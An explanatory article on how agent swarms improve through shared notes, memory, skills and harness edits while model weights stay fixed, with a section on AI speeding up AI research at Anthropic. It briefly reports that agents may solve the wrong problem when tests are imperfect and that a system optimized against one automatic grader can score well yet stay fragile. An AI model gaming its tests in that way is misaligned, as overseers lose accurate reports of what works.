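# Cumulative self-improvement in agent swarms: how a system can get better at a task while its models stay fixed

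## Agents, swarms and what can change when the model does not

Cumulative self-improvement in an agent swarm is a process in which many AI agents get better at some kind of task by improving the notes, instructions, tools and programs they work with and leaving the improved versions for later agents. The language models inside the agents don't change, so everything the system gains is stored in files.

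A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again. A model that spends six hours looking for a bug therefore ends with the same weights it started with, and a new copy started the next morning has no record of the search.

During a run, the model can draw on its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time. The window has a limited size and starts empty in each new session. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that in long projects each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". An agent that learns something useful therefore has to write it down outside the model. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a simple way to do this. Claude creates and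 edits files in a folder that persists between sessions, and reads back only the ones it needs.

### Sixteen agents and a shared folder

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early 2026, describes a project that contains most of the parts. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. (A compiler turns the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run.) Two weeks later, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

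Each of the 16 was an *agent*, a language model run in a loop in which it can use tools and act on the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code wrapped around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what text the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. Carlini's agents ran in Claude Code, a commercial product. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the product's documentation to identify Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

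*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop that such products share. The harness assembles the standing instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far, then calls the model. If the output is a request for a tool, such as reading a file or running a command, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the text is long enough to need condensing, and calls the model again. If the output is a final answer, the loop ends. The standing instructions have a slot for memory from earlier sessions and another for *skills*, which are stored instructions, sometimes with code, for doing one kind of task. One agent's writing becomes another agent's input through those slots and through any file the second agent opens.

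Definitions of the harness differ slightly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes its account as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts even the choice of model as part of the harness. But switching to a newer model changes the system's weights, so any gain from the switch is not evidence about what a fixed model can do.

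A *swarm* is many agents that work on the same or related tasks and can affect one another's work. In Carlini's team, no agent directed the others and they had no channel for messages, but they shared a git repository, a folder that keeps a record of every change. Each agent copied the folder into its own sealed workspace and claimed a task by writing a small text file into a directory of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the later one to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged in whatever the others had changed meanwhile, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Then the session ended, and a new one began in a clean workspace.

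The new session found *artifacts* in the repository, which are things that outlast the agent that made them and that later agents can use. Carlini had told the agents to keep extensive README files and progress notes, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches. The tests and the half-built compiler were artifacts too. A *generation* is one round of agents that starts from the artifacts the previous round left, and a *handoff* is the passing of work or knowledge to a successor through an artifact. Carlini's generations overlapped because sessions ended at different times. But nearly 2,000 sessions shared 16 places, or about 125 in a row for each place, so a late session inherited work from many earlier ones.

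### Weights, artifacts and computation

How well such a system performs depends on three things:

performance = f(weights, artifacts, computation)

Only the models' weights are fixed. Prompts, tools and the harness's own code count as artifacts if agents can edit them. Computation means how many agents run, for how long, and how much text they read and write.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, whose weights differed. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The computation for the Opus 4.6 run came to 2 billion input tokens (word fragments) and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000.

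The evidence on artifacts comes from a point where the agents got stuck. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel broke, the fault had to involve the files in that smaller set. Different sets exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again without any change to the model.

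That is a clear case of an artifact changing what a fixed model can do, but a human wrote the artifact. Carlini says most of the effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents. *Cumulative self-improvement* in the strict sense requires that the system's own agents make the gains and keep them in artifacts, and that later generations build on them. The compiler project partly meets this standard through the agents' notes and code.

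A product can also grow without the system becoming more able. A half-built compiler gets longer every day even if the agents working on it never get better at writing compilers. To test whether the system has improved, one would give new agents a new task of the same kind, once with the inherited artifacts and once without, keeping the model and budget the same. Carlini reports no such comparison. The budgets must match because a fixed model also gives better answers when it has more computation per task, for instance to make many attempts, which researchers call *test-time scaling*. Changing the weights as well, as when AI helps to build a better model, is a different process.

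When the weights are frozen and the budget is held equal, any improvement must come from the artifacts. *TerraLingua* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a simulated world in which short-lived agents leave texts for one another. Because the agents' parameters cannot change, their behaviour can grow more complex only through changes in the environment they share.

### The loop and the ratchet

The system improves in a loop. An agent proposes a change, such as a new script or a reworded instruction, and a test, another agent or a person checks it. The system then keeps or discards the change, a step called *selection*. The changes it keeps go into the store that the next generation starts from.

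Carlini's repository had this loop for code, but for a while the selection was too weak. Near the end of the project, the agents kept breaking old functions when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every upload and stricter rules to stop new changes from breaking working code. Carlini also warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or agents will solve the wrong problem.

The word *cumulative* comes from the study of human culture. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that only humans "accumulate modifications over time". Someone invents a crude tool, someone else improves it, and others take up the improved version, perhaps unchanged for many generations, until someone improves it again. This is called the *ratchet effect*, after the device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction.

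*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces many competing definitions to four conditions: a behaviour or its product changes, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat so that one improvement follows another. The last condition excludes many cases. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the tradition develops no further. A swarm in which every agent copies one useful script and none improves it also fails this condition.

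Homing pigeons met the four conditions in an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe. One bird learned a route home over 12 flights, then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and continued this way for five generations. The final routes were shorter than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs that had flown the route repeatedly, so practice alone did not account for the gain.

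Some researchers add a stricter condition, that the product must exceed what any individual could invent alone. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, point out that "could" is ambiguous, since an invention may be impossible for an individual in principle or merely out of reach in one lifetime. They therefore compare their simulated generations both with lone individuals who have the same short lifespan and with lone individuals who never die. The second comparison is practical for agents, because a larger budget lets a single agent run for longer. A swarm could well outperform one agent limited to a single session but still do worse than one agent given the swarm's whole budget.

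### What accumulation needs

A ratchet needs new variants, selection among them, storage, and transmission faithful enough that the next generation gets what the last one had. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to find out which processes matter most. A simulated group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps it invents another of the ten, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost. The rate of loss, which stands in for poor copying, explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30% when taken alone, and the rate of invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and accumulation jumped sharply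 as that share fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

The four rates had to add up to one, so less loss meant more creation, but loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently. The simulation also assumes that no complex trait can appear from scratch, which is harder to carry over to agents because a language model can write a long working program in one go. Invention therefore probably matters more in a swarm than it did in the simulation.

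Low loss also has a drawback. When the simulated group modified traits often and rarely lost any, it accumulated useless variants. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) reports a more severe case with language models. Four small models solved problems, checked one another's answers, stored the answers that every checker accepted, and then trained on them. The training changes the weights, so this is not a fixed-model system, but the results of removing single parts are still informative. The full system averaged 54.8% on four benchmarks, compared with 49.6% without the shared memory and 37.8% without the peer checks. The four models had averaged 41.5% at the start, so the system without peer checks ended up worse than where it began.

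Selection does not require understanding, though. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, reports that chains of people can improve a solution without accurately understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

### A worked illustration of retention

Invented numbers make the role of faithful transmission easier to see. Let *A* be the points on some test that inherited artifacts add to what the model would score without them. Each generation keeps a share *r* of what it inherited and adds *g* new points:

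A(next) = rA + g

Growth stops when a generation loses as much as it adds, which happens when (1 − r)A = g. The limit is therefore g/(1 − r). If g = 3, the limit is 30 points when each generation keeps 90% of its inheritance and 6 points when it keeps half.

| Share kept (r) | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 30 |
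| 1.0 | 3 | 15 | 30 | 60 | none |

All three systems look the same after one generation, so we can't distinguish a good ratchet from a bad one if an experiment stops there. Halving the share lost or doubling the rate of discovery doubles the limit. The values of r for real agents have to be measured.

The same arithmetic appears in a model of culture by Strimling and colleagues, in which a newcomer learns each of an elder's traits with a fixed probability and then invents a few more. *From cultural traditions to cumulative culture*, by Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, starts from this model and goes on to simulate a trait with many levels, each of which a learner has to master before the next. The average level rose and then settled. Making individuals ten times as inventive raised it by only about three levels, while accurate copying and having more people to copy from raised it much more.

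The formula treats r and g as constants, but both could change as the store grows. André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, borrow a story by Dino Buzzati in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher. Every morning they must climb the existing tower, and eventually the climb up and down takes the whole working day. Knowledge that each generation has to learn before adding to it can reach a limit in the same way, and *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* derives such a limit from the growing effort that learning requires. Carlini's agents faced a similar problem, spending significant time getting their bearings at the start of each session, especially once the project was large.

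André and Baumard show that growth need not slow down if old knowledge makes new knowledge easier to produce. *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) likewise concludes that exponential growth requires existing culture to raise creativity, since transmission alone cannot produce it. In the illustration, this replaces g with g + bA, where b is the extra discovery from each inherited point. The limit disappears once b reaches 1 − r. At r = 0.9, every ten inherited points would have to yield one additional new point per generation. If every ten inherited points instead reduce discovery by one point, because the next generation has so much to read, the limit falls from 30 to 15.

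The formula also contains no limit set by the model itself. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, with only partial success, and judged that it had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. One remaining fault was that the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Linux allows only 32 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

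## How this differs from AI that builds better AI models

When agents reach the limits of their model, as Carlini's did, the obvious remedy is a better model, and AI now does part of the work of making one. In *recursive self-improvement of models*, AI helps to build a better model, which then helps to build a still better one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Each round produces new weights, whereas a round of cumulative self-improvement keeps the same weights and produces new files.

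### Weights and scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey published in July, describe both processes in one notation. They treat an agent as a pair:

agent = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the *scaffold*, their word for the harness and everything stored in it: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent runs on some tasks, which produces a signal E, such as logs, test results, criticism or a proposed edit. An update rule U then turns the signal into a lasting change in one half of the pair:

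new Σ = U(earlier Σ, E), with θ unchanged

new θ = U(earlier θ, E), with Σ unchanged

An agent can change its scaffold directly, for example by rewriting a prompt file, but it can change its weights only indirectly, by supplying examples or scores to a training program that makes the adjustments.

Ren and colleagues exclude a run's temporary state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, from the pair because the system usually discards it when the task ends. Test-time scaling works on that temporary state. A system that samples 100 answers and submits the best may score much higher, but it starts the next question as it started the first. If it saves a lesson from those attempts and later agents read it, the lesson is an artifact and Σ has changed.

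A human engineer who upgrades the harness also permanently changes Σ, but the agent didn't cause that change. Carlini's test program was such an upgrade, and a second one would have required another idea from Carlini.

### What the difference means in practice

| | Changing artifacts | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Notes, skills, prompts, tools, control code | The numbers inside the model |
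| Who can do it | Anyone who can run the model and edit the files around it | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer allowed to train them |
| Time for one round | Often minutes or hours | Hours or days for a small adjustment, months for a new leading model |
| Main cost | Running agents to find and test the change | The same, plus training |
| Can people read it? | Usually, since it is text or code | No, they have to test the model |
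| Can people undo it? | Yes, one file or entry at a time | Yes, by going back to a saved copy of the whole |
| Other tasks | Often tied to the task it was made for | Can spread to other tasks, for better or worse |
| Other models | Can move to another model, though it may help less | Stays with the model that was trained |

Ren and colleagues likewise describe scaffold changes as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context, and weight changes as slower, more expensive and more stable. Carlini's sessions averaged under three hours, so a useful note from one session could reach a later one the same day.

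However, someone who can read a change may not be able to predict its effect. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions that organised a team of agents. The size of an edit barely correlated with the change in results (0.12 at most, in either direction). Both small and large edits could reverse a near-unanimous verdict on the team's work. A reviewer would therefore still have to run the agents to find out what each edit did.

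### When repetition becomes recursion

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in September by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), defines improvement as recursive when a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Its criteria cover gains on tasks, retention of existing capabilities and improvement in the update procedure. A program that rewords a prompt a thousand times and keeps the best version may end up with an excellent prompt, but this is only repeated optimization, because the program produces the thousandth wording in the same way as the first.

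This makes it useful to separate three kinds of gain. Suppose a swarm looks for bugs in software:

- **Better artifacts:** the agents write a checklist for one type of bug, and later agents find more of those bugs.
- **A better process for making artifacts:** the agents improve the instructions for turning a finished search into a checklist, so all later checklists are better.
- **Better weights:** someone trains the model on records of successful searches, and it finds more bugs even without a checklist.

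In the earlier formula, A(next) = rA + g, better artifacts raise A, the points that inheritance adds to the score. A better process raises g, the new points each generation adds, or r, the share of A kept from one generation to the next. Better weights raise the score the model gets without inheritance. They can also raise g, since a better model may write better checklists.

Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between *object-level* skills, which act on the task, and *meta-level* skills, which edit the agent's own setup. A meta-level skill is kept in the same store that it edits, so agents can improve it too. Coding agents that rewrite their own source code do this while their weights stay fixed.

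A fixed-model system can therefore be recursive in Wu and colleagues' sense, but it is not what Amodei describes. Wu and colleagues find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They find no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### SIA: first the harness, then the weights

Some systems change both the model and the harness. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to improve another. The improver, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the full logs of a worker agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. It then either rewrites the worker's harness or starts a training run that adjusts a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than retraining the whole model. On all three published tasks, the improver began by rewriting the harness and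 switched to training when scores stopped rising.

| Task | First harness | Best harness, original weights | After training | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data (score, 1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

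Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training builds a kind of intuition "that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their best evidence is the chip task, where harness changes made the program only 1.14 times as fast and almost all of the gain came from training.

The gene task is weaker evidence. The improvement there came with two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The harness search had never produced those lines, so training did help find them. But they are now an ordinary artifact that anyone could paste into the harness and use with the original weights.

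The legal task also blurs the distinction between improving a harness and training a model. The harness stage got most of its gain by building a conventional statistical classifier, which learns from examples which patterns of characters go with which charge. The harness therefore contained trained numbers of its own, even though the language model's weights hadn't changed. The final 70.1% should also be given less weight because the test cases weren't held out. During training, the model wrote scripts that ran on those cases, and the scripts' scores served as its reward.

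The abstract of a conference version, *SIA-W*, gives different figures for what training adds to harness changes: 16 percentage points on the legal task (versus 20 in the longer paper), a 19% shorter runtime on the chip task (versus 92%) and a 19% improvement on the gene task (versus 20%). Both versions report that training helped, but the size of the effect on the chip task is very uncertain.

SIA changes the worker's weights, but it isn't recursive in Wu and colleagues' sense, because the improver is the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout and nothing the worker learns makes the improver better. Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the improver to make better choices as future work. They also warn that both kinds of update are optimized against the same automatic grader, so the final system could score well on it and still be fragile if anything changes.

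### How a swarm's records become training data

Agents leave notes on purpose, but the harness can also log every instruction, tool call and result. Someone with access to the weights can then select the successful logs and train the model to produce similar output. In a simple version of this, Zhuang's four models trained on answers that their peers had accepted.

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), a two-stage method from Lee and colleagues, does this with the records of whole teams. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and improves the team's instructions.

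In the first stage, the weights stay fixed. For each task, the model writes a *workflow*, a text that lists the subagents to call, their order, their jobs and what each must return. Copies of the model carry out the workflow as a team. The model then compares the result with the best so far, keeps the better workflow and uses the feedback to write another. This stage alone is a small case of improvement through artifacts.

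In the second stage, the team runs each retained workflow 18 times, and the model ranks the results. The 15 best logs for each of eight tasks, minus one run that ended early, make a training set of 119. Lee and colleagues then delete the workflow from the opening prompt in those logs and train the model on what remains, so it learns to follow the workflow when given only the task. This moves the workflow from text that people can read and delete into the model's weights. Without the workflow in its prompt, the original model successfully passed work to a subagent in 1 of 110 runs. After one cycle of both stages it did so in 48, and after two cycles in 87.

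Lee and colleagues tested the trained model on three research tasks they had kept out of training. Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rated its work above the original model's in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On four public research benchmarks, the score per token of output rose to between 1.2 and 1.6 times its original level. Part of that gain comes from shorter output, as the raw score on one of the four rose only from 0.473 to 0.482. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2, about as much as scores vary between runs.

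Lee and colleagues also swapped workflows between models, which helps to separate the kinds of gain:

- When the original model carried out both sets of workflows, those written by the once-trained model won 64% of comparisons against its own. Better weights had produced better artifacts, and the artifacts also worked in the older model.
- When both models carried out the once-trained model's workflows, the trained model won 71%. The artifacts were the same, so this gain came from the weights.

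The training data contained only task work, yet the model also became a better judge. Its verdicts matched those of the outside models 73% of the time at first and 93% after two cycles. Unlike SIA, MASS therefore meets Wu and colleagues' condition that the update procedure improve. But two cycles and three test tasks are too few to show that the gains would continue.

Without any training, the frozen model found useful workflows for 11 of 12 tasks in 20 rounds of search. On each of the 11, its work with the workflow won all six outside judgments against its work without one. When a stronger model wrote the workflows, it reached this level sooner, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability of the model writing the workflows limits the speed of improvement. The 11 wins probably overstate the improvement, because a workflow is more likely to win by luck when there are 20 attempts, and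 strong workflows were often followed by much worse ones.

Records of teamwork may also be better training material than records of solo work. On five tasks, four of which had supplied training data, a model trained on team logs won 68.3% of judgments against the original model. A model trained on solo logs won 64.0%, even though it processed nearly 50% more tokens during training. Team runs were on average 2.4 times as long as solo runs and usually produced better work, so the quality of the examples may explain some of the advantage.

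A swarm with fixed weights can thus produce records that someone uses to train a model, perhaps months later.

### The model-building loop at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop at full scale comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that there was as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

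The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica reports values from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks without clear answers may have sped up less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the full case.

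METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current speed-up, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. People still direct the work, and Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon could.

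If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods that get more out of the same computation. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

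0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that 4 to 9 times as much is needed, then raises the current figure to perhaps 10 because researchers find the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

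Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more computation for experiments. This is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, compared with 100% for doubling both inputs. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computation separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

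If AI labour drives most of the progress, each better model directly speeds up work on the next. But if experiments matter as much, that loop also depends on how fast the company can add chips. Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

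Anthropic's models also do research inside harnesses, with prompts, tools and stored notes. Improving these could make the researchers faster and bring the next model sooner, even while the current model's weights stay fixed. The public estimates count any such gain as help from AI and don't show how much of it came from better prompts, tools and notes.

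## Shared memory and skills

Carlini's agents kept their notes in the project folder. This works for a single project, but after thousands of tasks the notes would no longer fit in a context window, and most would be irrelevant to the next task. Systems with *shared memory* therefore turn finished work into short lessons, store them in one place and pick out a few for each new task.

### How a lesson reaches the next agent

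In an invented example, an agent has to find a customer's oldest order on a shopping site. It opens the order history and reports the date in the last row. The answer is wrong because the history has four pages and the agent has seen only the first.

The harness has recorded the attempt as a *trajectory*, an ordered list of what the agent saw and did. Before the system can learn from this record, it has to determine whether the attempt succeeded. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge this without access to the right answer. A model then extracts one or more lessons from the trajectory, each with a title, a one-sentence description and content. Here the title might be "Look for further pages", and the content might advise sorting by date before naming the oldest item.

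Suppose the system has stored the lesson, and another agent later makes the same mistake with a list of product reviews. The system can keep two similar lessons or merge them into one about lists in general. *RecMem* (2026) describes a memory for long conversations that tries merging first, because separate entries would scatter one topic across the store. But merging can lose useful details if a model repeatedly summarises its notes.

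When a third agent has to find the cheapest item a customer ever returned, the system searches the store. ReasoningBank searches by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. The lesson about lists is a close match, so the harness adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The third agent starts with advice that the first lacked, and its attempt becomes the next trajectory.

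Lessons can develop over many rounds. Ouyang and colleagues traced one strategy for finding information about a particular user. At first it was only to look for navigation links. Later versions added rechecking identifiers, then using search and filters to make sure nothing was missing, and finally checking against the task's requirements. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so we don't know how many lessons develop this far.

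Earlier systems had parts of this cycle. As *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) recounts, Reflexion stored written feedback on an agent's attempts for use in later ones, and Voyager built a lasting library of skills. Voyager's agent played Minecraft, and its skills were small programs. ExpeL drew general insights from an agent's past runs. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager checked whether a new skill completed its own task, but not whether it made the agent worse at other tasks.

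### Four ways to store and revise lessons

More recent systems differ in what they store and in how much of that one revision can change. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which makes small edits to a shared playbook. *FORGE* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026) copies the best agent's memory to a whole population. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) organises lessons in a tree that different harnesses can use and extend.

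| System | What it stores | How it revises the store | What a new agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Separate strategies from successes and failures | Adds new entries | The entries closest to its task |
| ACE | A playbook of bullet points, with counts of how often each helped or misled | Adds or edits single points, removes near-duplicates | The playbook |
| FORGE | Rules, worked examples or both, drawn from failed runs | Learns from new failures, then copies the best memory to the population | The memory of its own instance |
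| EpiCon | Lessons with the relevant parts of images, grouped under general rules | Places, merges, splits and summarises groups | Rules, a past case, or nothing if none applies |

Ouyang and colleagues tested the ReasoningBank memory on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The memory started empty and grew as the tasks arrived one after another. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

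Lessons from failed attempts also raised the success rate. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Choosing the best of five attempts without memory raised the rate only to 42.2%. Judging attempts and writing lessons also takes computation, but making five attempts per task takes a lot of computation too, so extra computation probably doesn't explain most of the gain from memory.

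Zhang and colleagues designed **ACE** to prevent *context collapse*, in which a model rewrites all its notes at once and loses most of them. In one run of an earlier system, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent had achieved without notes. In ACE, the same model plays three roles. The first does the tasks and marks which notes helped or misled it, the second draws lessons from the results, and the third turns those lessons into short additions or corrections. Ordinary code then applies these edits and leaves the rest of the notes unchanged.

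On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. It reached 57.2% even without the right answers during learning, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. ACE did worse where such feedback was missing. On FiNER, which involves labelling terms in financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without the right answers. But under the same conditions, ACE gained 11 points on another finance benchmark.

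ACE's procedure for writing the playbook is fixed. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor in which agents also improve that procedure. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so using a single procedure for all tasks may be too rigid.

**FORGE** has the most swarm-like design of the four systems. Several instances of an agent defend a simulated computer network against an attacker. After an instance fails a run, a reflection agent that uses the same model turns the failure into a rule, a worked example or both. The instance reads these in later runs. At the end of each stage, FORGE copies the best-performing instance's memory to the population, a step called *broadcast*. Instances whose performance has settled stop learning, which saves computation.

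Bogdanov and colleagues tested four models, each with three forms of memory. In all 12 combinations, FORGE improved the average result by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 over agents with no memory, and by 29% to 72% over agents that learned alone, as in Reflexion. Agents without memory had strongly negative scores, so the improvement largely means smaller losses. The gains remained when instances never stopped learning, and the researchers conclude that broadcast produced them. Worked examples gave the best results for three of the four models, while rules used about 40% fewer tokens. These results come from one simulated network and one type of attacker. Broadcast also spreads any mistakes in the winning memory to every agent that receives it.

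Zeng and colleagues built **EpiCon** for tasks with images, such as reading charts, documents and transit maps. They trained two small memory models, each with 2 billion weights, while the *host models* that do the tasks stayed fixed. One memory model revises a lesson between attempts at the same question and decides which part of an image to keep with it. The other organises lessons from many questions into a tree, with individual lessons at the ends of the branches and general rules above them. For example, it can combine lessons from several transit maps into one rule about finding routes, which an agent receives when it has to read a new map.

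The test covered 4,538 questions from eleven benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues built each memory bank from 1,000 other questions, froze it and gave the agents one attempt at each test question. Across four combinations of harness and host model, the average score was 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than with no memory. The gain didn't depend on the newly trained weights, since the average rose by a further 0.9 to 3.6 points when the untrained host model did the memory work itself. Using the small trained models did cut the time taken by memory operations by about 67% to 74%.

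How the lessons were organised also affected performance. On ParseBench, a test of document reading, one system scored 57.1 with no memory, 52.2 with lessons stored in a flat list, and 67.3 with lessons from the same questions stored in a tree.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether one harness could benefit from another's experience. OpenAI's Codex built a bank from 1,000 questions, DeepSeek's harness used and extended it on another 1,000, and Codex then took the test with each version of the bank. They repeated this with the roles reversed. The extended bank raised Codex's average score by 2.1 points and DeepSeek's by 3.2.

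These gains may come from more experience rather than from another harness's contribution, because the extended bank drew on twice as many questions and no harness was tested after extending its own bank by the same amount. Most of Codex's gain also came from one document benchmark, where its score fell from 79.5 to 66.1 with the original bank and rose to 80.3 with the extended one. Its scores on the other ten benchmarks rose by about 0.9 points on average. On ParseBench, where Codex was the stronger of the two harnesses, its score fell by 4.5 points after DeepSeek's harness had worked on the bank, so a weaker contributor may damage a stronger one's memory.

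*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test such systems within a single benchmark or type of task. EpiCon's lessons also came from the same benchmarks as its test questions. However, a bank that Codex built with one host model also raised scores by an average of 3.2 points when Codex ran on another model.

### From memories to skills

A memory entry usually records what an agent learned from particular attempts, whereas a skill covers a whole class of tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format as a folder with a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and other files that may hold scripts, templates or examples. A skill explains how to do a job, while a tool only carries out an action and a search only supplies facts. The distinction between skills and memory isn't strict, because some systems call the short lessons that agents extract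 from their own runs "skills".

Li and colleagues measured how much skills help. They collected 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours, and paired them with skills that experts had selected. The skills could contain general expertise but not the answer to a particular task. Agents in 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task with and without the skills, usually three times each, and an automatic test determined whether they passed.

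Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where training probably already covers more of the procedures. With skills, the small model MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 without them.

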